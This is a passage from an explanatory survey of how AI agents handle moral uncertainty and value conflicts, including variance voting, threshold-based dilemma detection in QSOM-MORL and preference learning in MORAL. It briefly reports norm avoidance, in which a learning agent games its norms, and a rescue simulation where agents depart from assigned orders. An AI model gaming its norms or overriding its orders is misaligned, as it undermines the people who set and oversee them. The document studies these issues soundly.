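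The other method, *variance voting*, does not let the subagents vote tactically. The agent learns a Q-value for each theory, on the assumption that the compromise policy will also choose its later actions. It then rescales these Q-values so that they vary by the same amount under every theory, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of theory i's Q-values over the actions available in state s, and σᵢ measures how far its Q-values typically fall from that average in the states the agent encounters. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 100 also multiplies σᵢ by 100, so the change of unit has no effect. If we apply the formula to the table alone, the agent diverts the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75. Variance voting also chose the compromise in the experiments when the credences were fairly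 close.

Under variance voting, however, adding an option that no agent would choose can change which of the other options the agent picks. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to a trolley problem in which the agent either diverts the trolley towards one person or does nothing. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, so no agent would choose it under either. Yet adding it often switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The huge utilitarian penalty for doomsday increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which makes the difference between the other two actions small by comparison. With five people on the track and scores rescaled within this one situation, the agent's credence in utilitarianism must be above 0.5 for it to divert the trolley, and adding doomsday raises that threshold to about 0.89.

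The designer could delete doomsday, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this fix to more complex cases. They do not recommend one method over the other, and suggest that the choice may depend on the theories and the setting.

These methods let the agent act without asking anyone at the time, but people still have to supply the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. They also show how to train an agent under many credences, so someone can change them later without retraining it. A user could therefore set the credences herself, although she may find "60% utilitarian" no easier to interpret than a weight of 0.6 on affordability.

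### Credences that change with the situation

A moral theory may be easier to apply in some situations than in others. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) illustrates this with FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. One room contains an unconscious patient and another scarce insulin, and FROBO can save only one of them. Its single deontological rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which requires it to save the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but only if the blockade continues, and FROBO has neither the time nor the computing power to forecast that reliably.

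Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each action:

cₐ(t) = α · g(a, t) · c(t)

Here c(t) is the original credence in theory t, g(a, t) measures how reliable the theory's judgement of action a is in this situation, on a scale from above 0 up to 1, and α rescales the products to add up to 1. FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin, g is 0.1 for the unreliable utilitarian judgement and 1 for the deontological one. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to credences of 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient, both judgements are reliable, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

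Other circumstances can lower the agent's confidence in rules. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park should count for less when an ambulance needs to reach an injured person, because whoever wrote it did not anticipate that case.

The idea is sensible, but the adjustment doesn't change the decision in this example. Szabo and Modgil give the insulin a score of 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the patient a score of 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. With the original credences, the insulin scores 0.6 and the patient 1.2, so FROBO would save the patient even without the adjustment. The adjustment would matter if the patient's deontological score were 1 instead of 3. FROBO would then save the insulin with the original credences, by 0.6 to 0.4, and the patient with the adjusted ones, by 0.4 to 0.13.

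Adjusting credences for each action can also lead the agent to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, two forms of utilitarianism rank the insulin above the patient. The first scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3. After adjustment, the second theory has a credence of 0.4 for the insulin but 0.87 for the patient, so the patient has the higher total, 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not consider it a problem.

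That defence depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, it still ranks the insulin higher by the same margin, but the insulin now wins by 1 to 0. Ecoffet and Lehman treat such a shift as leaving a theory's preferences unchanged. The reversal is therefore hard to justify unless zero marks something meaningful, such as the boundary between good and bad actions.

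Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust credences this way or that agents should. They suggest that, when there is time, an assistant could discuss the conflict with its user and learn which considerations matter to her in that situation.

### Agents that depart from their orders

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues studied a different problem, in which an agent with an order finds a moral reason to depart from it. In their simulation, a rescue vehicle had to collect one assigned victim and could come across others on the way. The grid was 20 by 20 cells, with five victims and five hazard zones. The vehicle had 45 units of time to reach each victim, could carry two at once, and had to take them to a safe haven. The researchers compared five designs on the same 1,000 random scenarios. The table shows how often each design completed the assigned rescue when entering a hazard broke a norm but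 took no extra time.

| Agent | Detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | When this raises its utility score | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Never | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | When this raises its utility score | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | When this raises its utility score and the assigned rescue remains possible | Yes | 81.1% |

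The dutiful agent kept its commitment to the assigned victim, broke no norms, and still rescued more victims on average than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.54 versus 1.36). One likely reason is that the utility score measures only the situation just after the vehicle picks up an extra victim, so a detour can score well even if it leaves too little time for the remaining rescues.

In another set of runs, each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent then completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues, because the direct route was often slower than the detour. The deontic agent completed 81.3%, and the dutiful agent completed 81.2% and saved the most victims.

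For an agent that must act alone, the dutiful design is a promising model. A household agent built this way could give energy to the neighbours as long as the house stayed at the temperature Anna asked for. But the designers chose both the norms and the utility score, which adds 100 points for a rescue and subtracts 100 for a death. When hazards took no extra time, the rule against entering them prevented about 19% of the assigned rescues. A person in charge might well have told the vehicle to drive through. None of the five agents could ask, so the experiment doesn't show whether departing from an order works better than deferring.

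### Does a person who approves a proposal really decide?

An agent can also propose one action and wait for the user's approval, which formally gives her the last word. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes this "in the loop" control from monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary ("on the loop") and from setting its objectives and reviewing the results ("over the loop"). In-the-loop control is the strongest and slowest of the three, but it turns into rubber-stamping when the user has many decisions to approve.

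People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, and act on its incorrect advice. There is also evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, the bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. All three conditions could apply to Anna at seven in the evening, when she is cooking dinner and the agent presents a proposal based on price data she hasn't seen.

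*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that some people may follow a recommendation because doing so makes them less accountable. Anna can then blame the agent for recommending the large share, while the manufacturer blames Anna for approving it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly notes that a system can shift professionals' attention, confidence and responsibility even though a human operator remains responsible for the final decision. If so, asking for approval can weaken the accountability that was meant to justify asking.

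But people do not always surrender their judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back. This shows that the tool's influence can fade, although it doesn't show that the judges weighed its advice well. The size of automation bias also varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so designers can reduce it, for example by helping users form accurate expectations of the system or prompting them to think before accepting a recommendation.

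Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, where researchers can count how often people accept bad advice. To study a choice between warmth and fairness, they could randomly vary what the agent proposes on similar evenings. If Anna approves whatever it proposes, whether that is the large share or buying from the national grid, the proposals are determining the outcome. Her approval would then fail the tracking condition, because the agent's behaviour would not respond to her reasons.

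She might have more control if she spent half an hour in October setting a minimum for each value and deciding what the agent should do in an emergency. The agent could then settle many conflicts by itself, on terms she chose when she had time to think. It should still ask her about serious conflicts that those terms do not cover. It also needs to keep a record of what it did so that she can review its trade-offs and correct them.

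## How can an agent recognise a value conflict?

Anna can leave routine decisions to the agent only if it notices when no available action meets all her minimum levels. Chaput and colleagues designed a learning algorithm, QSOM-MORL, to run this check. It extends an earlier algorithm, QSOM, using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which the agent receives a separate reward for each value. In the *bootstrap phase*, the agent practises in a simulator and learns how well different actions serve each value. In the *deployment phase*, it stops adjusting its actions and checks each new situation for a dilemma. It asks the user about any dilemma they have not already settled.

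### Finding actions worth offering

An agent that has learned only one good way to run the house can't offer the user a choice when values conflict. It has to search endless combinations of six energy quantities for actions that favour different values. QSOM simplifies this search with two *self-organising maps*, which replace the endless situations and actions with a limited number of typical ones. To improve a typical action, the agent changes the action's quantities slightly at random, then moves the action towards the changed version if the result is better than the old Q-value.

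With four rewards, "better" is ambiguous, because the altered action may help the neighbours but leave the house colder. QSOM-MORL therefore divides the practice among five *exploration profiles*, each with its own maps, Q-values and weights. The general profile gives every value a weight of 0.25. Each of the other four gives 0.9 to a single value and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the rest. A profile counts the altered action as an improvement if

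ρ · r + γ max (ρ · Q(s′, a′)) > ρ · Q(s, a)

Here ρ is the profile's list of weights, and the dot multiplies each value's number by its weight and adds the results. The left side is the weighted reward just received for the altered action, plus the discounted weighted Q-value of the best next action. The right side is the weighted Q-value of the original action.

Suppose the profile specialised in well-being has an action with Q-values of (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), and an altered version has (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If we ignore later rewards, the weighted score rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the profile moves towards the altered version. With weights of 0 on the other three values, the score would not change. The small weights also keep the profile from losing much well-being in exchange for gains in the other values. Each of those three values would have to rise by 0.45 to offset a fall of 0.05 in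 well-being.

The agent uses the weights only to search for actions, never to choose one for the user, but they can still affect which actions the user sees. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that some compromises on the Pareto front do not come first under any set of weights. Suppose the possible actions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 0.5, which beats the compromise's 0.45. But a user who wants at least 0.4 on both values would accept only the compromise. If every profile leads the search away from it, the agent will report a dilemma that a better search would have avoided. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* acknowledges that hand-set profiles can leave gaps, and suggests a curiosity-driven search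 instead.

The agent also has to try its actions about equally often before it compares them. If Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there are no later rewards, an action that always earns 0.8 has a Q-value of 0.217 after three tries and 0.766 after thirty. Two equally good actions could therefore look very different. A lucky result distorts the comparison further when the agent has tried an action only a few times.

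Chaput first had the agent pick actions at random during practice, expecting it to try each action in a state about equally often, but in some states it did not. The standard deviation of the number of tries per action within a state averaged 2.4 and reached 6.6. When the agent instead picked the action it had tried least, the average fell to 0.4, and no two actions in the same state differed by more than one try.

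This makes comparisons fair within a state, but the agent still gets little practice in rare states. Anna may most need a reliable list of options on an evening with a hard frost and a power shortage, which may also be when the agent's estimates are worst.

### Why every situation looked like a dilemma

The thesis chapter first treated an action as unsatisfactory if it carried any regret, so a situation was a dilemma whenever the Pareto front contained more than one action. In the first experiments it always did, so the agent classified every situation as a dilemma.

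One problem is that Q-values are continuous, so a negligible difference can keep a bad action on the Pareto front. An action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the others. The exploration profiles make this worse because they are designed to find actions that excel on different values. Each additional value also gives an action another chance to outscore its rivals.

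A rough calculation shows that a long front is poor evidence that a situation deserves the user's attention, because chance alone would produce fronts about as long as those observed. In the 2023 experiments, the agent compared 45 actions at each step, nine from each profile. Suppose that their scores on the four values were random and unrelated. The front would then contain a single action only if the one that scored highest on well-being also scored highest on the other three values, which has a probability of (1/45)³, or about 1 in 91,000. On average, the front would contain about 18 actions. Chaput and colleagues found between 5 and 28, with an average of 16.

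Comparing actions only with one another also doesn't show whether any of them is good. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, gives the example of three actions with Q-values of (3, 4, 3.5, 3), (1, 2, 3.5, 3) and (5, 3, 2.5, 3). The first dominates the second, but neither the first nor the third dominates the other. The first and third are both fairly good if the highest possible Q-value is 5, but very bad if it is 20.

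### Measuring actions against a standard

Chaput's solution was to compare each action with a fixed standard. Alongside the ordinary Q-values, the agent keeps a second table in which it pretends that every action earns the maximum reward of 1:

Qₘₐₓ(s, a) ← α [1 + γ max Qₘₐₓ(s′, a′)] + (1 − α) Qₘₐₓ(s, a)

The result is the highest Q-value that the action could have had after the same amount of practice. Dividing the ordinary Q-value for value k by this number gives the action's *satisfaction ratio* for that value:

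satisfaction ratio = Qₖ(s, a) / Qₘₐₓ(s, a)

For the action that always earns 0.8, the highest possible Q-value is 0.271 after three tries and 0.958 after thirty. The action's own Q-value more than triples over that period, but its satisfaction ratio stays at 0.8. The ratio therefore corrects for the amount of practice, though not for luck. It is also easier for a user to interpret. In the thesis chapter's example, a Q-value of 6 is quite good if the highest possible is 7, and much less satisfactory if it is 11.

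The user then sets an *ethical threshold*, written ζ, which gives the lowest ratio she accepts for each value. An action is acceptable if it meets the threshold on every value, and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. The definition in the 2023 paper also lets the user give several alternative lists of minimums. An action then needs to satisfy only one list, but it must satisfy all of that list:

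a is acceptable ⇔ there is a list i in ζ such that Qₖ(s, a) / Qₘₐₓ(s, a) ≥ ζᵢₖ for every value k

s is a dilemma ⇔ no proposed action a is acceptable

*Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (Chaput, 2025) uses thresholds of 0.5 for well-being, 0.75 for equity, 0.5 for environmental sustainability and 0.6 for affordability. Suppose Anna has set these thresholds and the agent has found two actions with the following ratios, invented for illustration.

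| | Well-being | Equity | Environmental sustainability | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Action A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Action B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Action A misses the equity threshold by 0.05, and action B misses the well-being threshold by 0.1. Neither is acceptable, so the agent asks Anna. If she lowers her equity threshold to 0.65, action A becomes acceptable and the agent takes it without asking.

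That change applies every evening, however little Anna gains by it. If she would accept less equity only when the house gets properly warm in return, she can keep her original list and add a second one, (0.75, 0.65, 0.5, 0.6). Action A satisfies the second list. An action with ratios of (0.55, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7) satisfies neither, although it would have passed if she had simply lowered the equity threshold. Chaput and colleagues give an example with two values, in which a user accepts either at least 0.6 on both or at least 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Ratios of 0.9 and 0.5 are acceptable, but 0.5 on both is not.

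With a weighted sum, enough warmth always makes up for a loss of equity, whereas with Anna's original threshold, no amount of warmth makes up for an equity ratio below 0.75. Deschamps argues that preferences that can't be reduced to weighted sums better reflect what real users want but are considerably harder to handle, especially if good outcomes cannot make up for bad ones. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also favours separate rewards, partly because they are a natural place to require a minimum on each value.

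### Setting the thresholds

A user has to choose these numbers before seeing their effects. Respondents to a questionnaire on the system Chaput describes struggled to set them, and one suggested inferring people's preferences from their choices instead. Knowing what the agent can achieve would help, because some values are harder for it to satisfy than others. Environmental sustainability was particularly hard in the simulator, so a user who asks for 0.8 on everything may find that no action is ever acceptable. But the thesis chapter warns that showing people what the agent can achieve may encourage them to settle for it.

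If the thresholds are too high, the agent classifies almost everything as a dilemma. When Chaput tried the system himself for 10,000 steps, every step counted as a dilemma under the thresholds he had chosen. The agent did not ask him 10,000 questions, because it could reuse his answers in similar situations. If a designer of the system can set the thresholds too high by accident, other users probably will too.

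The problem grows with the number of values. If an action has an 80% chance of meeting each threshold, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of meeting all four but only an 11% chance of meeting ten. The chances are lower when values conflict, because an action that does well on one tends to do badly on another. Chaput considers four values already a high number and leaves open how many the method can handle.

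If thresholds are too low, the agent settles conflicts that the user would have wanted to see, and she cannot tell which ones. Chaput therefore recommends setting thresholds too high rather than too low, since unnecessary questions are a burden but do not lead the agent to take unwanted actions. This is reasonable as long as the user reads the questions, but high thresholds no longer protect her if she gets so many questions that she starts approving the first option on the list.

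The questionnaire gives some idea of how people feel about being asked. Respondents saw four situations and rated whether they agreed with the system's classification of each. Chaput reports 75 answers in which respondents were content to have the situation treated as a dilemma, and 17 in which they were not. Some of those who objected would have preferred the agent to handle it. But respondents were only imagining four decisions, and they might be less willing to be asked about hundreds.

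### What the definition misses

Even with sensible thresholds, the agent misses some trade-offs. Suppose Anna has lowered her equity threshold to 0.65 and the agent finds action C, with ratios of (0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8). Actions A and C are now both acceptable, so the situation is not a dilemma. In the thesis version, the agent chooses the acceptable action with the highest total Q-value, which is also the one with the highest average. If both actions have the same highest possible Q-value, it picks C, whose ratios average 0.725, over A, which averages 0.7. The house then gets only the minimum warmth Anna said she could accept, although she might have preferred a much warmer house and slightly less for the neighbours.

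The agent therefore still uses a single score when it chooses an action, even though the designers had removed that score from learning. The score does less harm here, because the agent can only choose among actions that Anna has said she could accept. But within that range, the agent trades warmth against equity at a rate that nobody chose. It could instead ask Anna whenever two acceptable actions differ greatly on some value, though she would then have to answer some of the questions that the thresholds were meant to avoid.

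Under this definition, a situation can also count as a dilemma when values do not conflict. During a severe power shortage, one action might have ratios of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4) and still be the best available on all four values. No action meets Anna's thresholds, so the situation counts as a dilemma, but she has no trade-off to make. The ratios can be this low because the highest possible Q-value assumes perfect rewards on every value at every step, which may be physically impossible that evening. The agent should take the best action and tell her that it falls short of her thresholds. It could identify these cases by checking whether the Pareto front contains only one action. This check works well for ruling out a conflict, although the front is a poor test for detecting one.

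A more serious gap arises when the rewards leave out a value. In these experiments, the rewards came from AJAR, a framework in which a separate *judging agent* evaluates each action against one moral value by weighing arguments for and against it. One formula Chaput gives for the reward divides the number of accepted arguments in favour by the number accepted on both sides, so three in favour and one against would give 0.75. But if nobody wrote an argument about noise, running a loud heat pump outside the neighbours' bedroom at midnight can score well on all four values, in which case the agent detects no dilemma and does not ask.

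Anna might object to the noise if she saw the decision in advance, but the agent uses its existing values to choose which decisions to show her. To find the conflicts it misses, she would have to review a sample of the decisions it considered unproblematic.

The rewards can also be misleading for values they do include. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes *norm avoidance*, in which a learning agent games its norms instead of behaving as the designer intended. An action learned this way could have a high satisfaction ratio for equity and still treat the neighbours unfairly.

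### Detecting conflicts without scores

Agents that reason with explicit rules or goals can detect a conflict without numerical thresholds. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), a planning agent has a list of values and works out which of them it can satisfy together. It faces a *moral conflict* if it cannot satisfy them all. One response is to temporarily set aside as few values as possible so that it can satisfy the rest. If several equally small sets of values could be set aside, someone still has to choose between them.

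This approach can distinguish a conflict caused by tonight's circumstances from one that would arise from any starting situation. QSOM-MORL doesn't make this distinction, but it would help Anna. She needs to make one decision if the neighbourhood is short of power tonight, but if her thresholds are impossible to meet on any night, she should revise them instead of answering more questions.

The drawback is that each value is either satisfied or not. Someone has to set a cut-off for well-being, such as 19 degrees in the living room, and the planner then treats 18.9 degrees and 10 degrees as equally unsatisfactory. QSOM-MORL also uses a cut-off, but it keeps the ratios, so it can show Anna whether an option misses her threshold narrowly or badly.

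Other agents check actions against norms, such as obligations and prohibitions. Alcaraz describes Jiminy, an architecture that determines what an agent may do from the arguments and preferences of several stakeholders, such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer, and has a procedure for dilemmas in which no action complies with all the norms. A household agent of this kind could include the neighbours as stakeholders, whereas Anna's thresholds protect their interests only as far as she chooses. But Alcaraz notes that reasoning from explicit norms often works poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. This problem is more likely to arise with an energy grid than with a set of office rules.

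### Conflict and uncertainty

Many agents ask for help when they are uncertain, but an agent can be sure what its actions will do and still face a value conflict. Suppose the agent has managed hundreds of January evenings and can predict to within half a degree how cold the neighbours' homes will get if it takes the large share. If it asks only when it cannot predict the results of its actions, it will not ask here, and it may take the large share and leave the neighbours cold.

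The cost rule from the off-switch literature is better, because it depends on how sure the agent is of the user's choice. *MORAL* (2022) likewise describes an agent that questions people to infer how much weight they give each objective, a method known as *active learning*. Such an agent will ask Anna about the neighbours if it does not know how much she cares about equity. But once it is confident that it knows her weights, it has little reason to ask again, however much is at stake that evening. It will then do what she would have done if its estimate is right, though she loses the chance to reconsider. If the estimate is wrong, she may not find out until the neighbours complain.

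The table compares the triggers in two situations. In the first, the agent knows that every option will seriously harm one of Anna's values. In the second, it has a new battery whose effects it cannot yet predict, but its current estimates show no conflict.

| What prompts a question | Known conflict | Unfamiliar battery |
|---|---|---|
| No action meets the user's thresholds | Asks, if the harm puts every option below a threshold | Acts on unreliable estimates |
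| The agent is unsure what its actions will do | Acts | Asks, or gathers more data |
| The agent is unsure what the user wants | Asks only if it cannot predict her choice | Acts, if it knows her preferences |

QSOM-MORL is weak in the second situation because it stores one estimate for each ratio, with no record of how reliable that estimate is. If action A's estimated equity ratio were 0.74, just below Anna's threshold of 0.75, the agent would ask her about her values even if a few more tries would have raised the estimate to 0.8. The estimates are also frozen during deployment. If the electricity tariff changes in March, an action that the agent learned under the old prices may no longer be affordable, but its ratio stays the same and the agent still treats it as acceptable.

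The thesis chapter suggests either returning regularly to the bootstrap phase or letting the agent learn during deployment while tracking its uncertainty. In 2025, Chaput still listed uncertainty as future work, including uncertainty about what the agent observes and what its actions will do.

The agent could combine the two kinds of test by storing a range for each ratio. If the range for action A's equity ratio is 0.66 to 0.72, even the highest estimate is below Anna's threshold. If every other action also clearly misses a threshold, the agent should ask her. If the range for action A is 0.70 to 0.80, the agent cannot yet tell whether there is a dilemma, and it should first try to find out by practising in the simulator or getting a better forecast. If there is no time to do so, it can still ask Anna, but it should tell her that action A may be acceptable.

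## How should the agent ask, and how does it learn from the answer?

When the agent finds no action that meets Anna's thresholds, it has to ask her a question she can answer while cooking dinner. It should also learn enough from her answer to avoid asking the same question tomorrow. The table compares five kinds of answer a designer could have the agent request.

| Answer | What the user has to do | What the agent learns |
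|---|---|---|
| Weights, such as 0.4 for equity | Put a number on each value without seeing the results | How to rank every action in every situation |
| Thresholds | Set a minimum for each value | When to ask, but not what to do if every action falls short |
| A choice between actions | Compare a few options for tonight | What to do tonight, and in situations the user considers similar |
| A comparison of two courses of behaviour | Look at two sequences of actions and pick the better one | A little about the user's weights |
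| Reasons in words | Explain a choice | Why the user made it, perhaps including something the agent's model lacks |

Asking users for weights can save questions because one answer covers every decision, but users cannot easily predict what a change in weights will do. This is partly because, as Chaput and colleagues note, the agent's behaviour does not change in proportion. Suppose the agent can choose between one action with ratios of 0.9 for well-being and 0.2 for equity, and a second with 0.3 and 0.7. Anna's weights for the two values add up to 1. If she raises her weight on equity from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent still chooses the first action, but if she raises it from 0.54 to 0.55, the agent switches to the second.

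People's reasons carry information that numbers cannot. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) mentions methods that ask people to explain their choices. Anna could mention the new baby next door, for instance, but someone would still have to translate her sentence into a form the agent can use. Chaput warns that people often lie to themselves about ethics, so the reason Anna gives may not be her real one.

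### Choosing an action and a context

QSOM-MORL asks the user to choose between actions. Discarding the dominated actions still leaves about 16 on average, so the agent also removes near-duplicates. If two actions differ by less than 3% in each of their six energy quantities, the agent keeps only one, since consuming 600 Wh instead of 590 Wh makes little practical difference. In the 2023 experiments, this left between two and seven actions, four on average.

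The filter compares what the actions do and ignores their Q-values. Draining the battery and buying from the national grid might have almost the same Q-values, but *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* argues that the user should see both because they are different ways of handling the conflict. One weakness of the filter is that two nearly identical actions can have different estimates if they come from different exploration profiles, and the agent may drop the one with the better estimate for equity.

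Anna then sees the current situation and two bar charts. One compares the quantities of energy in each option with the average across the options, so she can tell at a glance that one option takes twice the average from the grid. The other chart shows how well each option would serve each value, with a line for the highest Q-value it could have had. She picks an option and uses sliders to set a lower and an upper bound for each of the eleven numbers that describe a situation. These bounds define a *context*, and the agent stores the chosen action with it. When it next detects a dilemma, it checks whether the new situation falls inside a stored context:

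context c covers situation o ⇔ bₖ ≤ oₖ ≤ Bₖ for every k

Here oₖ is the k-th number describing the situation, and bₖ and Bₖ are its bounds. Suppose Anna chooses to buy from the national grid and sets this answer to apply between 18:00 and 22:00, when the battery is below 20% and the neighbourhood's supply is between 10% and 40% of its maximum. She leaves the other eight sliders at their full range. If a dilemma arises at 20:00 the next day with the battery at 15% and the supply at 30%, the agent buys without asking. If the battery is at 25% instead, the agent asks her again.

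The prototype shows the user the sliders before the options. The thesis chapter suggests that showing the options first might be better, because the conflict could guide the user's reasoning. This seems right, since Anna can hardly say how widely her answer applies before she knows what it is. The prototype also requires an immediate answer, even at three in the morning. The chapter proposes that the agent could instead take a default action, such as the one with the highest average, and list unsettled dilemmas for the user to review later.

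Reusing an answer can lead the agent to repeat an action when another is now better on every value, and the interface does not show this risk. The agent checks only whether the situation is inside the bounds before repeating the stored action, but the action's Q-values can vary within a context. The agent already has the numbers it needs to detect when another action has become better, and it could then ask again.

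### Why automatic grouping failed

Setting eleven pairs of bounds is tedious, and Chaput first tried to have the agent group similar dilemmas by itself. Each of the five exploration profiles already sorts situations into a limited number of typical states. Two dilemmas belonged to the same group if each profile put both in the same state. This guaranteed that every action had the same Q-values throughout a group, so the agent could safely reuse an answer.

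However, the groups were far too small. With 144 typical states per profile, a run of 10,000 steps produced 1,826 groups, and a user would have had to answer one question per group. 55% of the groups contained a single situation. Small groups are likely because all five profiles must agree before two situations are grouped together. If each profile independently had an 80% chance of putting two similar situations in the same state, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

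Chaput then tried AING, a clustering algorithm that processes dilemmas one at a time. It adds each dilemma to the nearest existing group if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new group. Chaput suspects the algorithm kept starting new groups because the dilemmas arrived in a seemingly random order. Early dilemmas were far apart, so each became its own group, and having so many groups made the algorithm set a distance limit too strict for later dilemmas to meet.

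Chaput could have changed the distance formula to get fewer groups, but he feared that the groups would not reflect any real similarity. A move from 2:00 to 2:01 probably makes no difference to the user, but a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might. The user has to say which differences matter, and users may disagree. When Chaput set the contexts himself, he needed 42 answers for 10,000 dilemmas. Chaput and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the system proposes groups and the user accepts, rejects, merges or splits them.

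### Learning weights from comparisons

Instead of storing answers as rules, the agent in *MORAL* uses them to estimate the person's weights, which it then applies in every situation.

The agent uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task. To learn how to weight these rewards, the agent starts with a probability distribution that treats all permitted weights as equally likely. It trains for a while with the average weights, then shows a person two *trajectories*, which are records of its behaviour over a stretch of time. The person picks the better one, the agent updates the distribution, and the cycle repeats.

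The update needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability that someone with weights w would prefer trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A ≻ B | w) = exp(w · r(A)) / [exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B))]

Here r(A) lists the total reward that A earned on each objective. Under this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, people usually choose the trajectory with the higher weighted reward and make most of their mistakes when the two are close. After n answers, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the likelihood of every answer:

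P(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(q₁ | w) · … · P(qₙ | w)

Suppose trajectory A is a warm week that scores 4 on well-being and 1 on equity, and trajectory B is a cooler week that scores 1 on well-being and 4 on equity. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose only three sets of weights are possible. Anna prefers B.

| Weights (well-being, equity) | Probability before | Likelihood of choosing B | Probability after |
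|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

For the last row, the weighted rewards are 1.6 for A and 3.4 for B, which gives a likelihood of 0.86. The agent multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and rescales them to add up to 1. Its average weight on equity rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Every set of weights keeps a probability above zero, so later answers can correct the agent's estimate if Anna pressed the wrong button.

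For speed, the experiments used a simpler likelihood, min(1, exp(w · [r(B) − r(A)])). This equals 1 for any weights under which B is at least as good as A, so the three probabilities would become 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46.

### Choosing the next question

A person will answer only so many questions, so the agent should choose informative ones. MORAL samples pairs of trajectories from the agent's recent behaviour and asks about the pair with the highest score:

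min(1 − P(A ≻ B), 1 − P(B ≻ A))

Each probability is an average over the current distribution of weights. The two terms add up to 1, so the score is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the agent considers both answers equally likely, as it does for the pair in the table.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that this method, called *volume removal*, always gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, because Anna could only guess between them. Even when the options differ, the question may be too hard. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

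They recommend choosing the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. For the pair in the table, the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit and Anna's averages 0.73 bits across the three sets of weights, so the gain is 0.27 bits. For identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

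Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in simulations, and users in a study with a real robot found the questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also found that it reduced wrong answers, especially to early questions. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer for people who cannot decide, and have the robot stop when no remaining question is worth asking. But reducing the agent's uncertainty is not always useful. If the agent would act the same way whether Anna's weight on equity is 0.7 or 0.8, asking her questions to find out which it is would waste her time.

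### The Delivery experiment

The main test of MORAL took place in Delivery, a simulated grid of 16 by 16 cells. The grid had 12 locations that needed packages, 12 people to help and 12 dirty tiles to clean, which was more than the agent could finish in its 50 steps. It also had eight vases, which broke if the agent stepped on them. The agent had a hand-written reward for deliveries and learned two more rewards from demonstrations. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both tried to avoid the vases.

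A program simulated the person by preferring whichever trajectory came closer to a target ratio of the three tasks, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. The researchers tried every combination of 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio. After 25 answers, most of the trained agents matched their target almost exactly, and few did worse than another trained agent on all tasks. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases because the hand-written delivery reward did not account for vases.

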